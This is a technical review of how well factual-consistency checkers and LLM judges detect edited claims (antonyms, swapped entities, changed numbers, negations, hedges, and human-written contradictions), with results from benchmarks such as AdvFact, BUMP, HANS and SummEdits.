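| FEQA | 77.93% | 29.40% | 42.33% | 50.23% |
| DAE | 71.77% | 24.18% | 34.95% | 35.00% |
| NLI with BERT | 79.92% | 34.18% | 23.11% | 36.14% |
| NLI with RoBERTa | 83.30% | 17.16% | 31.00% | 34.77% |
| NLI with ELECTRA | 68.79% | 46.12% | 38.83% | 41.82% |
| *Accepting every claim* | 87.67% | 0% | 19.81% | 26.82% |
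| *Supported / unsupported claims* | 441 / 62 | 0 / 670 | 102 / 413 | 118 / 322 |

The last two rows suggest that most of FactCC's fall from 86% to 13% reflects a change in the share of supported claims, from nearly nine in ten of the unedited claims to none of the antonym claims. A program that accepted every claim would beat all six checkers on the unedited claims and then drop by 88 points, more than any of them, without reacting to the edit at all. FactCC got 433 of the unedited claims right. Since 441 were supported, it could have reached that score without catching any unsupported ones.

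The label counts show that FactCC was good at catching swapped names and bad at catching antonyms, however the drops are interpreted. On the antonym set, accuracy is the share of false claims caught, which was 13%. On the entity set, FactCC gave 381 right answers, of which at most 118 can be supported claims, so it must have caught at least 263 of the 322 false ones, or 82%. The same arithmetic puts its catch rate for changed numbers between 44% and 69%.

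AdvFact's copied source sentences give the cleanest measure of how much an antonym changes a checker's behaviour, because the unedited sentences are all supported and the edited ones are all labelled unsupported. The RoBERTa model rejected 7.2% of the sentences before the edit and 12.4% after it. DAE's rejections rose from 33.0% to 34.8%. FEQA had the largest increase, from 19.0% to only 27.8%. The two groups don't contain exactly the same sentences, and about a tenth of the antonym edits have the wrong label, but a checker that could reliably detect antonyms would still have rejected most of the edited sentences.

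This comparison also explains some apparent improvements in AdvFact. On human-written summaries, FactCC's accuracy rose from 40.62% to 63.20% when antonyms made the claims false. FactCC rejected 59% of the correct summaries, which reword their articles heavily, and 63% of the altered ones, so its accuracy rose mainly because rejection was now the right answer.

### What FactCC had seen in training

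FactCC's training data explain why it detected changed names better than antonyms. The rules that generated its unsupported examples swapped entities and numbers, among other changes, but never replaced an ordinary verb, adjective or noun. FactCC caught at least 82% of the swapped names in the FaccTe version, while the other five checkers each caught at most 69%. On antonyms, it did worst of the six. Its score on them rose sharply when Chen and colleagues added such edits to its training data, which supports this explanation.

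FactCC's middling result on numbers is also consistent with its training data. AdvFact mixes plain number swaps, which were in that data, with comparisons and date arithmetic that went beyond it, such as "two years before 2021" in place of "in 2019". The only paraphrases in the training data came from translating sentences into another language and back, so FactCC was trained on few claims that expressed the same meaning in very different words.

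FactCC seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of alteration, a narrower skill than comparing a claim with its source. A high score on a test made with the same rules as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a checker will catch other errors.

### Names and reversed meanings in recent checkers

The better checkers of 2026 rarely miss a plainly reversed meaning. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a test of MARC, a checker that compares AI meeting assistants' answers with the meeting transcript. For the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inserted one error into each of 239 correct answers, and every error contradicted the transcript.

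MARC caught 55 of 58 reversed claims and 93 of 95 errors that credited a statement to the wrong participant, which is a kind of name swap. It did worst on changed numbers, catching 44 of 56. All 239 answers were wrong, so these figures don't show how often MARC rejects correct ones.

Longer claims give an error more places to hide. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, planted errors in summaries of roughly 100 to 200 words, based on news and encyclopedia articles, and told language models to name the type of error. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each named the right type for 62% of the entity errors, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so for 57%. These scores understate how many errors the models noticed, because a model that spotted a wrong name but filed it under another heading got no credit. Bai and colleagues also counted the answers of three models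 by category, which shows how often each model called a faulty summary error-free:

| Planted error | GPT-4o missed | DeepSeek-V3.2 missed | o3 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation, or a forecast stated as fact | 3 of 85 | 5 of 81 | 1 of 81 |
| Swapped entity or oversimplified term | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 0 of 28 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| Wrong pronoun, or two subjects merged | 4 of 63 | 11 of 61 | 1 of 58 |
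| Reversed order or cause | 18 of 30 | 15 of 29 | 11 of 28 |
| Invented detail | 0 of 38 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 33 |

The totals differ slightly because some answers had no usable label. The first row is closest to AdvFact's antonyms, and misses there are rare. Swapped entities look harder, but three misses in only 20 examples are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. That category also includes subtler errors than a plain swap, such as shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue".

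The models did worst when the summary reversed the order of two events or turned an effect into a cause. These edits change only how the events are related, much as an entity swap changes only who or what a fact is about. The three models missed between 39% and 60% of these edits.

A checker may also miss few errors because it flags too many summaries. GPT-5 labelled only 41% of the accurate summaries as error-free. Some of the errors it flagged may have been real, since human reviewers found flaws in 2 of 20 supposedly accurate summaries. The test may also lack some hard cases, because Bai and colleagues discarded examples that GPT-4.1 classified as faulty.

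All the models in the table are older than the strongest available in late 2026, so current LLM judges may do better. Decision models may be weaker here, since most of the Reader A misses that Hobbs and Hinson's agents examined were single wrong details.

### Numbers in recent language models

Checkers' handling of numbers has improved less evenly. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested small versions of the open language models Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a BERT model trained for the task. It used claims from FEVER and 16 edits that keep the label. When digits were written as words, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.2% and BERT's from 94.0% to 81.6%.

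The number words probably did not cause the drop. Changing "didn't" to "did not" lowered the two models' scores to 47.3% and 81.8%, and replacing adjectives with synonyms had almost the same effect. Three such different edits are unlikely to do equal harm, so the cause is more likely something common to all the edited sets, such as the way the software rebuilt the sentences. Mistral, given no examples in its prompt, lost only 2.5 points when digits became words.

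Edits that disguised the spelling lowered scores far more. Replacing letters with similar-looking characters, as in "5candal is a M3xican band", reduced Mistral's score from 72.7% to 46.6% at the heavier of two settings.

Mamta and Cocarascu also compared claims with and without dates. Llama and Mistral did worse on claims with dates under all three prompt styles, and the gap for Llama was 11 points when the prompt included examples. Gemma did slightly better on claims with dates under two of the three styles. None of the 16 edits is meant to put a wrong value in a claim, so *FACTEVAL* cannot show whether these models detect wrong values.

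In October 2026, Aarnes and Setty tested how models handle claims with edited numbers. They took real claims containing numbers from the QuanTemp dataset, gave each model the correct evidence, typically about 535 words long, and instructed it to label the claim true or false. Three of their edits have a harmless and a harmful version: "3.5%" can become "three point five percent" or "thirty-five percent", "50 years" can become "about 50 years" or "about 5 years", and an exact figure can become a range that does or doesn't contain it. The other three edits replace the figure with a random one, flip its sign, or hide it behind "####", and the edited claims always count as false.

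The table gives the share of originally true claims that each model rejected. Rejection is a mistake in the first row and correct in all the others.

| Change to a true claim | Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 264 | 22% | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| "About" and a wrong value | 139 | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong value, in changed notation | 216 | 86% | 86% | 79% | 70% |
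| Wrong range | 190 | 93% | 92% | 87% | 82% |
| Random figure | 216 | 90% | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Flipped sign | 52 | 39% | 54% | 36% | 27% |
| Hidden figure | 216 | 17% | 20% | 16% | 9% |

Aarnes and Setty put GPT-5.4 Pro's overall accuracy at 74%, but the edits in the last two rows lower that figure, and both are debatable tests. Without them, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 90% of the altered claims. It rejected fewer claims with a hidden figure than claims with no edit, which suggests that it treated "####" as a blank to ignore. Whether "a rate of ####" is false or merely incomplete is a matter of convention. A flipped sign can reverse a claim about earnings, but many people write "fell -5%" to mean a fall of 5%, and only 52 claims had a flipped sign.

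GPT-5.4 Pro accepted about one wrong figure in ten, even though it had the right evidence. That is far better than most of the 2021 checkers did on changed numbers, though the two tests use different claims and edits. GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the unedited true claims, so some of its correct rejections may have had nothing to do with the number.

Changing only the form of a number had little effect. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 80% of true claims after such an edit, compared with 78% before, and Qwen3-8B accepted 85%, compared with 86%. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, had more trouble when the value changed along with the notation. It caught 87% of random figures but only 70% of wrong values in changed notation, where it often had to convert between words and digits to compare them.

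Ordinary training can make a model much worse at detecting such edits. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B only on unedited claims, the share of unedited true claims it accepted rose from 86% to 96%. But it rejected only 6% to 13% of the edited claims, depending on the type of edit. They conclude that the training taught the model to confirm a claim's wording instead of checking it against the evidence. True and false claims in a dataset may differ in topic, phrasing or type of evidence, and changing one number in a claim leaves most of those clues in place. A developer who tested only on unedited claims would have thought the training improved the model.

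The untrained Qwen3-8B did well when the source was a single sentence. In VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, the claim stays the same and a number in the source changes. Aarnes and Setty found that 96.7% of the model's usable verdicts were correct. It judged the claim correctly against both versions of the source in 84% of pairs, with unusable answers counted as errors. The short sources (median 26 words) probably helped, since the model hardly had to search for the relevant figure.

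Small changes to numbers remain the hardest to catch. On QuanTemp, the untrained Qwen3-8B was wrong on 12% of claims when the new figure was within 10% of the old one, and on 3% when the figure had changed by more than 100%. Changed numbers accounted for 12 of MARC's 20 misses on meeting transcripts, typically with a single altered digit in an otherwise correct answer.

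## Inserted negations, hedges and added detail

Inserting "not" can reverse a claim while leaving every other word in place. For example, a source might read, "The Harwick ferry is running again after a two-week closure." All five words of the claim "The ferry is running again" appear in the source. "The ferry is not running again" contradicts the source, yet five of its six words appear there. Unlike a name swap, a negation leaves the topic, names and figures unchanged, so a checker that matches those will miss the contradiction.

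*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) divides understanding a negated sentence into recognising the negation word and working out its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. For example, if the ferry operator made no comment, "The operator did not say the ferry was running" is true, but "The operator said the ferry was not running" is false.

What a negation does to the correct label depends on how the source relates to the original claim:

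| The source... | Original claim | Negated claim |
|---|---|---|
| supports the original claim | Supported | Unsupported |
| contradicts the original claim | Unsupported | Supported |
| leaves the original claim open | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The ferry source doesn't mention fares, so it supports neither "The operator raised fares" nor "The operator did not raise fares" (last row). A tester who negates an unsupported claim and automatically relabels it "supported" will mislabel such cases.

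### How training data can tie "not" to contradiction

FactCC's developers made some of their unsupported training examples by negating sentences that the source supported. A model trained on data like this can learn to reject negated sentences without checking the source. Suppose a program makes one unsupported version of each of 1,000 supported sentences. 100 of the originals contain a negation, which their unsupported versions keep, and the program inserts "not" into 250 of the others. The data then contain 450 negated sentences, of which 350 (78%) are unsupported, so a model that rejected every negated sentence would be right about 78% of them. People who write contradictions by hand can create the same imbalance, because adding "not" is the quickest way to contradict a sentence.

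A checker that treats negation as a sign of error would reject supported claims that contain a negation. It would also have no basis for flagging an edit that removes a necessary "not". The checker would score very well on a test that only inserts "not" into supported claims, so the test would reveal neither problem.

### When hedges and details change support

Here is another invented source: "The Harwick ferry resumed service on Monday. The operator did not raise fares. Monday's sailings were busy. A faulty valve may have caused the closure." It supports every original claim in this table.

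| Edit | Original claim | Edited claim | Still supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added | The ferry resumed service. | The ferry did not resume service. | No |
| Negation removed | The operator did not raise fares. | The operator raised fares. | No |
| Scalar negation | Monday's sailings were busy. | Monday's sailings were hardly busy. | No |
| Hedge added | The ferry resumed service. | The ferry might have resumed service. | Yes |
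| Hedge removed | A faulty valve may have caused the closure. | A faulty valve caused the closure. | No |
| Detail added from the source | The ferry resumed service. | The ferry resumed service on Monday. | Yes |
| Detail added from elsewhere | The ferry resumed service. | The ferry resumed service at dawn. | No |

Scalar negation uses words such as "hardly" and "barely", which place a description near the bottom of a scale but don't always reverse its meaning. "The ferry barely reached the harbour" still means that the ferry got there, so the sentence doesn't contradict a report of its arrival, although the source would also need to support the claim that it only just made it.

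A source supports a hedged claim only if it states the point at least as strongly. A source that calls something certain supports the claim that it is probable, and one that calls it probable supports the claim that it might happen, but neither inference works in reverse. Readers may still object to "might have resumed" when the source is definite, because the hedge suggests doubt where there is none. Entailment doesn't capture that objection, so a developer who cares about it has to write a separate rule.

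Added detail makes a claim stronger, so the detail needs its own evidence. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a claim that thermodynamics provides laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium. The source covers only energy conservation, so the claim as a whole is unsupported.

People are often more lenient. In *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with biomedical training reviewed 120 medical answers into which a language model had planted errors. Checks against the full sources found no definite error in about 14% of the answers. Most of these had a plausible addition that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted, which a human labeller may well accept.

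Meeting assistants remove hedges and add details without prompting from a tester. *Evaluation-as-Search* sorts 1,049 faulty answers from three assistants by type. In 27% of them, the assistant turned a vague remark into a confident claim, and in another 13% it presented a tentative discussion as a settled decision. A further 10% contained invented or over-specified action items. The sample includes only answers that the checker MARC flagged, so the counts leave out any similar errors it missed. MARC caught 15 of 18 invented details that the researchers planted.

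### Editing a graph of meaning

AdvERSEM, the 2025 test by Dhole and colleagues, covers most of these edits. It makes them in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that writes the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, and labelled links show how they relate: ARG0 usually marks whoever performs an action, and ARG1 whatever the action affects. Sentences that describe the same event in different grammar can share one graph. A simplified graph for "The ferry resumed service on Monday" looks like this:

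```
(r / resume-01
   :ARG0 (f / ferry)
   :ARG1 (s / service)
   :time Monday)
```

The "01" identifies one dictionary sense of "resume". To negate the claim, AdvERSEM would take these steps, all carried out by GPT-4o:

1. It converts the sentence into the graph, guided by ten worked examples in the prompt.
2. It receives the graph, the intended label and a description of the edit, and adds the line `:polarity -` under "resume-01".
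3. It turns the new graph back into text: "The ferry did not resume service on Monday."
4. It compares the new sentence with the original, without seeing the source, and decides whether they contradict each other. They do, so the new claim stays in the set with the opposite label.

The model adds detail by attaching a new branch, such as a related event, to the graph. It can hedge by placing the whole claim under a verb like "doubt".

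GPT-4o inserted a negation into 68% of the FEVER training claims, but only 7% of claims had one that survived the final filter, compared with 63% for hedges meant to change the label. Adding "not" to a sentence should nearly always contradict it, so either the rewritten sentences had lost the negation or GPT-4o failed to detect the contradiction. Human readers also rejected most of the labels they checked for label-changing edits. The 200 claims that Dhole and colleagues corrected by hand are therefore the better test.

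They gave the evidence and each claim to four language models with no task-specific training and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Edit | Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label stays the same** | | | | | |
| Topic added | 20 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Attribution added | 20 | 74 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
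| Related event added | 20 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Sentence structure reversed | 20 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 80 |
| Hedge | 20 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Focus shifted | 20 | 79 | 75 | 90 | 80 |
| **Label changes** | | | | | |
| Adverb negation ("definitely not") | 20 | 53 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| "Not" added | 17 | 59 | 65 | 65 | 88 |
| "Not" removed | 3 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Scalar negation ("hardly") | 20 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
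| Hedge ("doubts that") | 20 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Hedges that change the label were the hardest edits, with the four models averaging 54% accuracy on them. This ranking excludes removed negations because there were only three. The models averaged about 60% on adverb and scalar negations. GPT-4o was right on 89% of the label-preserving edits and about 57% of the label-changing ones.

GPT-4o evidently reacted to many of the label-changing edits, so its scores near 50% aren't quite the same as guessing. A checker that overlooked an edit would repeat its verdict on the original claim. GPT-4o judged 83% of ordinary FEVER test claims correctly, so it would have scored only around 17% if it had overlooked every label-changing edit. With 20 claims per type, though, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

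The labels on the hedges are also open to dispute. One example adds "The general public doubts that" to the start of a claim about the screenwriter Andrew Kevin Walker's birth date and reverses the label. A biography is unlikely to report what the public doubts, so under the strict definition the edited claim is unsupported whether or not the date is right. Some of the models' apparent errors on these hedges may therefore be labeling errors in the test.

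The high scores for added detail have the opposite problem. One edit adds "and it was released in 2015" to a claim about the album *Honeymoon* and keeps the original label, which is correct only if the evidence gives the year. The models could answer only "supports" or "refutes", so they had no way to mark a detail as unverified. When the original claim was supported, a model scored a point by accepting the addition, so a score of 90% may partly measure how often models accept unsupported details.

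### Negated answers in hallucination tests

In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) negated the answers in three existing datasets. HaluEval contains summaries, dialogue replies and answers to questions. BamBoo contains statements about research papers, and SelfCheckGPT-WikiBio contains sentences from machine-written biographies. In these datasets, "hallucinated" and "faithful" mean roughly "unsupported" and "supported".

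GPT-4o rewrote each text by adding "not" once to reverse its label. Three runs of GPT-4o, with different randomness settings, then checked the negation and the new label. Only texts for which all three runs approved both were kept, which reduced the set from 6,257 to 1,950. Seo and colleagues read all of these and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or false.

They tested four small open models, giving each two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after negation. Half the texts in each version of each set are hallucinated and half are faithful, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

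| Model | Answers to questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 61.7 → 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 67.9 → 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 64.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 58.7 → 50.2 |

Scores on the two BamBoo sets also fell, by 20 to 66 points. These drops are harder to interpret because Seo and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall, without balancing the labels. Reversing every label in an unbalanced set can change F1 by itself.

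Accuracy was near 50%, but the models leaned heavily toward rejecting texts. After negation, HaluEval had 600 hallucinated and 600 faithful texts. Mistral correctly rejected 578 of the hallucinated texts but accepted only 39 of the faithful ones. Llama 2 accepted 78 faithful texts and Qwen3 accepted 37. Llama 3 accepted the most, 186, which is still less than a third. This pattern is consistent with models treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, though the experiment can't show whether they learned that from their training data.

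Some of the rejections may have been correct. For the question "What male actor starred in The Messenger?", the original hallucinated answer was "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen", and adding "did not" was supposed to make it faithful. The source lists Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole as stars of the film, but that doesn't rule Sheen out, and the new answer doesn't name anyone who did star in it. The instructions to GPT-4o required the negated text to agree with real-world facts, which is a different standard from being supported by the source.

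Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. With four worked examples and written reasoning, Llama 3 scored 69.9% on HaluEval before negation and 51.1% after.

### Negation and hedging in 2026 models

Strong language models now catch most plain negations when given the source text. MARC, which runs on GPT-5.2, missed 3 of the 58 reversed claims in its test. Smaller checkers still struggle. Rao and Callison-Burch trained one with a billion parameters and sorted its mistakes on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. A single category, confusion over negation or time, accounted for 32.8% of them.

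*MedFabric* offers a direct comparison between kinds of edit. GPT-4o changed a word or so in each of 646 medical answers, for example from patients "with" head injuries to patients "without" them. An LLM-based checker that had the evidence caught these shares:

| Edit | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Negation reversed | 58.8% |
| Name or term swapped | 66.2% |
| Unsupported clause added | 66.7% |
| Number or dose changed | 76.5% |
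| Direction or comparison reversed | 82.4% |

Kwok and colleagues don't name the checker, and they present these figures only to show how the types of edit compare. The figures cover 545 edits, about 60 of them negations, so the gap between negations and swapped names could easily be chance. The gap between negations and numbers is less likely to be. All the rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary errors, because the researchers kept only false answers that GPT-4o had chosen over the true ones.

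Newer models also mishandle negation when they answer questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) turned questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer for 52% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 40%. Some of these repeats may be reasonable guesses that the odd question was a typing error. The six open models in the test repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the way such models process negation, which is to suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative. This fails when the original answer is too strongly established. A checker has an easier task, because its prompt contains both the claim and the evidence. If it processes "not" in a similar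 way, it may be most likely to miss false denials of well-known facts, but this experiment did not test that.

The closest evidence on hedges comes from Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short premises such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion with "might", "probably" or "certain" followed. Most of the models answered without reasoning first. On plainly worded questions, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of the valid conclusions and rejected 87% of the invalid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid ones but rejected only 65% of the invalid ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B got 98% of both kinds right. These figures cover overstatements but also other patterns of inference, such as wrongly concluding that two events are probable together because each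 is probable alone.

Small changes to the question had a much larger effect. Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but only 18% of the time when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Opus 4.7 dropped from 78% to 21%. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can be a request for agreement in English, so that "yes" means the statement is correct. The models may have lost points for reading the question in this ordinary way. Instructions for an LLM judge can avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the source supports the claim.

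## Subtle contradictions written by people

People who deliberately falsify a correct summary use more than the swaps and negations that programs insert, and their contradictions can escape notice in two ways. A false claim can reuse the source's words but get wrong who did what to whom, or it can use new words, so that no phrase in it clashes with a phrase in the source. Suppose the source reads, "The ferry operator sued the harbour authority in March. The case is still before the court." The claim "The harbour authority sued the ferry operator in March" is an example of the first kind, and "The ferry operator won its lawsuit against the harbour authority" is an example of the second.

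| False claim | Words also in the source | What a checker has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour authority sued the ferry operator in March. | All | Which side sued the other |
| The two sides have put their quarrel behind them. | Only "the" | That a pending lawsuit means a continuing quarrel |

### Shared words as a shortcut

Two tests from 2019 isolated the weakness that the reversed lawsuit exploits. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models accept a hypothesis whenever all its words appear in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from sentence templates. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in all of them but entails it in only half.

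Four models trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, accepted nearly every hypothesis in the HANS test set, true or false. The strongest, BERT, scored 84.1% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it was right 0% of the time when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Few examples in MNLI penalized models for ignoring word order. In 2,158 pairs, every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise and the premise entailed it. Only 261 pairs had the same overlap without entailment. In 133 of those, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could treat them as a special case and still ignore word order. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data fixed most of the errors on HANS. But when McCoy and colleagues left out the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses,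 BERT classified all of those in the test as non-entailment. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that passive premises don't entail their hypotheses.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found the same problem in models that decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their software reordered the words of real sentences to make pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and five people judged each pair. A BERT model trained on questions from Quora scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33% on the reordered ones. About 31% of the reordered pairs are real paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have scored almost as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the model's training raised its score on the reordered pairs to 85%.

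### BUMP's errors and metrics

HANS and PAWS test single sentences. BUMP, from 2022, tests whole checkers on news articles and summaries, with errors that people wrote. For 693 of its 889 minimal pairs, Ma and colleagues asked for a particular type of error, and for the other 196 the writer could choose. They sorted the errors by the part of the statement that is wrong. They also divided most of them into intrinsic errors, made from the article's own material, and extrinsic ones. That makes seven types:

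| What is wrong | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| The action or state (predicate) | 133 | 104 |
| Its subject or object (entity) | 156 | 177 |
| Its time, duration or place (circumstance) | 104 | 111 |
| A pronoun or other reference (coreference) | 99, not divided | |

Five of the free-form errors fitted none of these types.

Ma and colleagues ran twelve metrics, some of which measure only general similarity between texts. BLEU and ROUGE-2 count shared word sequences. BLEURT, like BERTScore, compares texts with the help of a language model. CoCo measures how much less probable a summary becomes when the relevant part of the article is missing. These are the 2022 results, in percent, for the 693 pairs with an assigned error type:

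| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly | Intrinsic errors only | Extrinsic errors only | ROC AUC, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 60.1 |
| CoCo | 90.8 | 88.7 | 92.6 | 56.4 |
| DAE | 87.9 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 63.7 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 71.5 |
| BERTScore | 81.4 | 77.3 | 85.9 | 55.0 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 75.8 | 80.7 | 62.0 |
| BLEURT | 74.5 | 70.9 | 81.4 | 55.1 |
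| SummaC | 68.4 | 70.3 | 74.0 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2 | 57.1 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| BLEU | 66.1 | 51.5 | 76.2 | 50.6 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.1 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.7 | 59.5 | 57.2 |

The second column includes the coreference errors, which is why some of its figures lie below both of the next two.

BARTScore comes first at ranking pairs but only fifth by ROC AUC, and a simple model gives an idea of how much its scores must vary from article to article. Suppose the scores of correct summaries follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an error always lowers the score by the same amount $\delta$. However small $\delta$ is, the metric ranks every minimal pair correctly. But its ROC AUC is

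$$\text{ROC AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. BARTScore's 60.1% corresponds to a $\delta$ of about $0.36\sigma$, and QAFactEval's 71.5% to about $0.80\sigma$. Real errors don't all have the same effect, so these values are rough. Still, they suggest that an error typically moves BARTScore by much less than a change of article does. Ma and colleagues conclude that metrics like this need calibration before anyone uses them to classify summaries.

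SummaC and FactCC did poorly on both measures. SummaC's ROC AUC was probably low partly because it averages over sentences, most of which are still correct.

### Why errors made from the article's own words are harder

All twelve metrics ranked fewer pairs correctly when the error was intrinsic than when it was extrinsic. The gap was largest for the metrics that count words, at about 25 points for BLEU and 21 for ROUGE-2. For BARTScore it was only one point. An extrinsic error usually adds a word that isn't in the article, which counting words can detect. An intrinsic error replaces one word from the article with another that is also in the article, so counting words is less effective.

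A subtle contradiction written by a person can even increase a summary's word overlap with the article. One summary said that flash floods hit St Louis, and the writer changed the sentence to "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". The article uses "pummeled" for what the storms did to the central United States, so the edit added a word from the article. For intrinsic errors in the action or state, BLEU scored the correct summary higher in only 39.7% of pairs. In the rest, the false summary scored the same or higher.

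### "Signed" and "is considering signing"

Ma and colleagues compared two writers' edits to the same summary about the footballer Jordan Henderson. One writer, who had been assigned an error type, changed "urged" to its opposite, "discouraged", and the altered summary scored lower on all twelve metrics. The other, who had no assigned error type, changed the statement that Henderson had signed a new contract to say that he "is considering signing" one. That version scored lower on only eight metrics.

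"Discouraged" directly contradicts the article's "urged". To catch the other edit, a checker has to infer that a player who "has committed his long-term future to the club" is no longer considering the matter. The article also uses the phrase "signing a new deal" when describing Henderson's advice to a teammate, so the false version matches the wording of that passage better than the true one does. Another writer changed a building's "communal" lift shaft to a "private" one. The article says that several businesses use the lift but never calls it communal or private. Only four metrics scored the correct summary higher than the false one, compared with nine when the assigned error replaced the lift shaft with a staircase.

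Ma and colleagues picked these examples to show how hard free-form edits can be, but the averages are less clear. Eight of the twelve metrics ranked slightly more of the free-form pairs correctly than of the assigned ones. This may be because 63% of the free-form errors were extrinsic, compared with 39% of the assigned errors, and extrinsic errors are easier to detect. In a fairer comparison, limited to extrinsic entity errors, eleven metrics did worse on the free-form edits and SummaC's result hardly changed. ROUGE-2 dropped from 86.1% to 69.4%, DAE from 93.9% to 79.0%, and BARTScore only from 97.4% to 95.2%. There were only 62 free-form errors of this type and every metric judged the same ones, so a few unusually hard edits could have caused much of the drop.

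People's errors also differ from those summarisers make. Most metrics had a ROC AUC between 70% and 84% on a comparable collection of machine-written summaries from the same news sources, while most of their scores on BUMP were between 50% and 70%. A summarising model also assigned lower probability to BUMP's edited summaries than to its own output. BUMP is therefore better evidence of which contradictions a checker can miss than of how often it will miss one in ordinary use.

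### LLM judges on SummEdits

None of the twelve metrics tested on BUMP is an LLM judge. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tests several such judges on SummEdits, a new collection in which a language model writes the edits and people label them. An annotator first reads a document and confirms that a short summary of it is flawless. GPT-3.5 Turbo then makes many small edits to the summary, some harmless and some not, and the same annotator marks each edited version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. Labeling is quick because the annotator already knows the document, and adding a new subject area costs about $300.

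Laban and colleagues dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the total, which left 6,348 summaries from ten areas, including news, US bills, sales calls and scenes from Shakespeare. Annotators who labelled the same summaries agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. One of the edits, to a summary of a Shakespeare scene, changes a warning that an alliance with the Volscians endangers Rome into a warning that an alliance with the Romans endangers the Volscians.

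Laban and colleagues also ran the checkers on 150 examples from the FactCC project, most of them with errors that rules had inserted. The table gives balanced accuracy in 2023, in percent:

| Checker | Rule-made errors | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 65.7 |
| DAE | 67.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 82.4 |
| People (estimate) | | 90.9 |

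SummaC beat GPT-4 on the rule-made errors but trailed it by almost 24 points on SummEdits. Laban and colleagues suspect that the specialised checkers had overfitted to the quirks of simple, rule-made errors.

SummEdits also contains easy cases, because GPT-3.5 Turbo often made several changes at once. Average balanced accuracy rose from 59.2% on summaries with one kind of error to 74.1% on those with four. GPT-4 did best on summaries with an inserted negation (92.7%) and worst on those with an antonym (81.3%) or an altered entity or phrase (82.2%).

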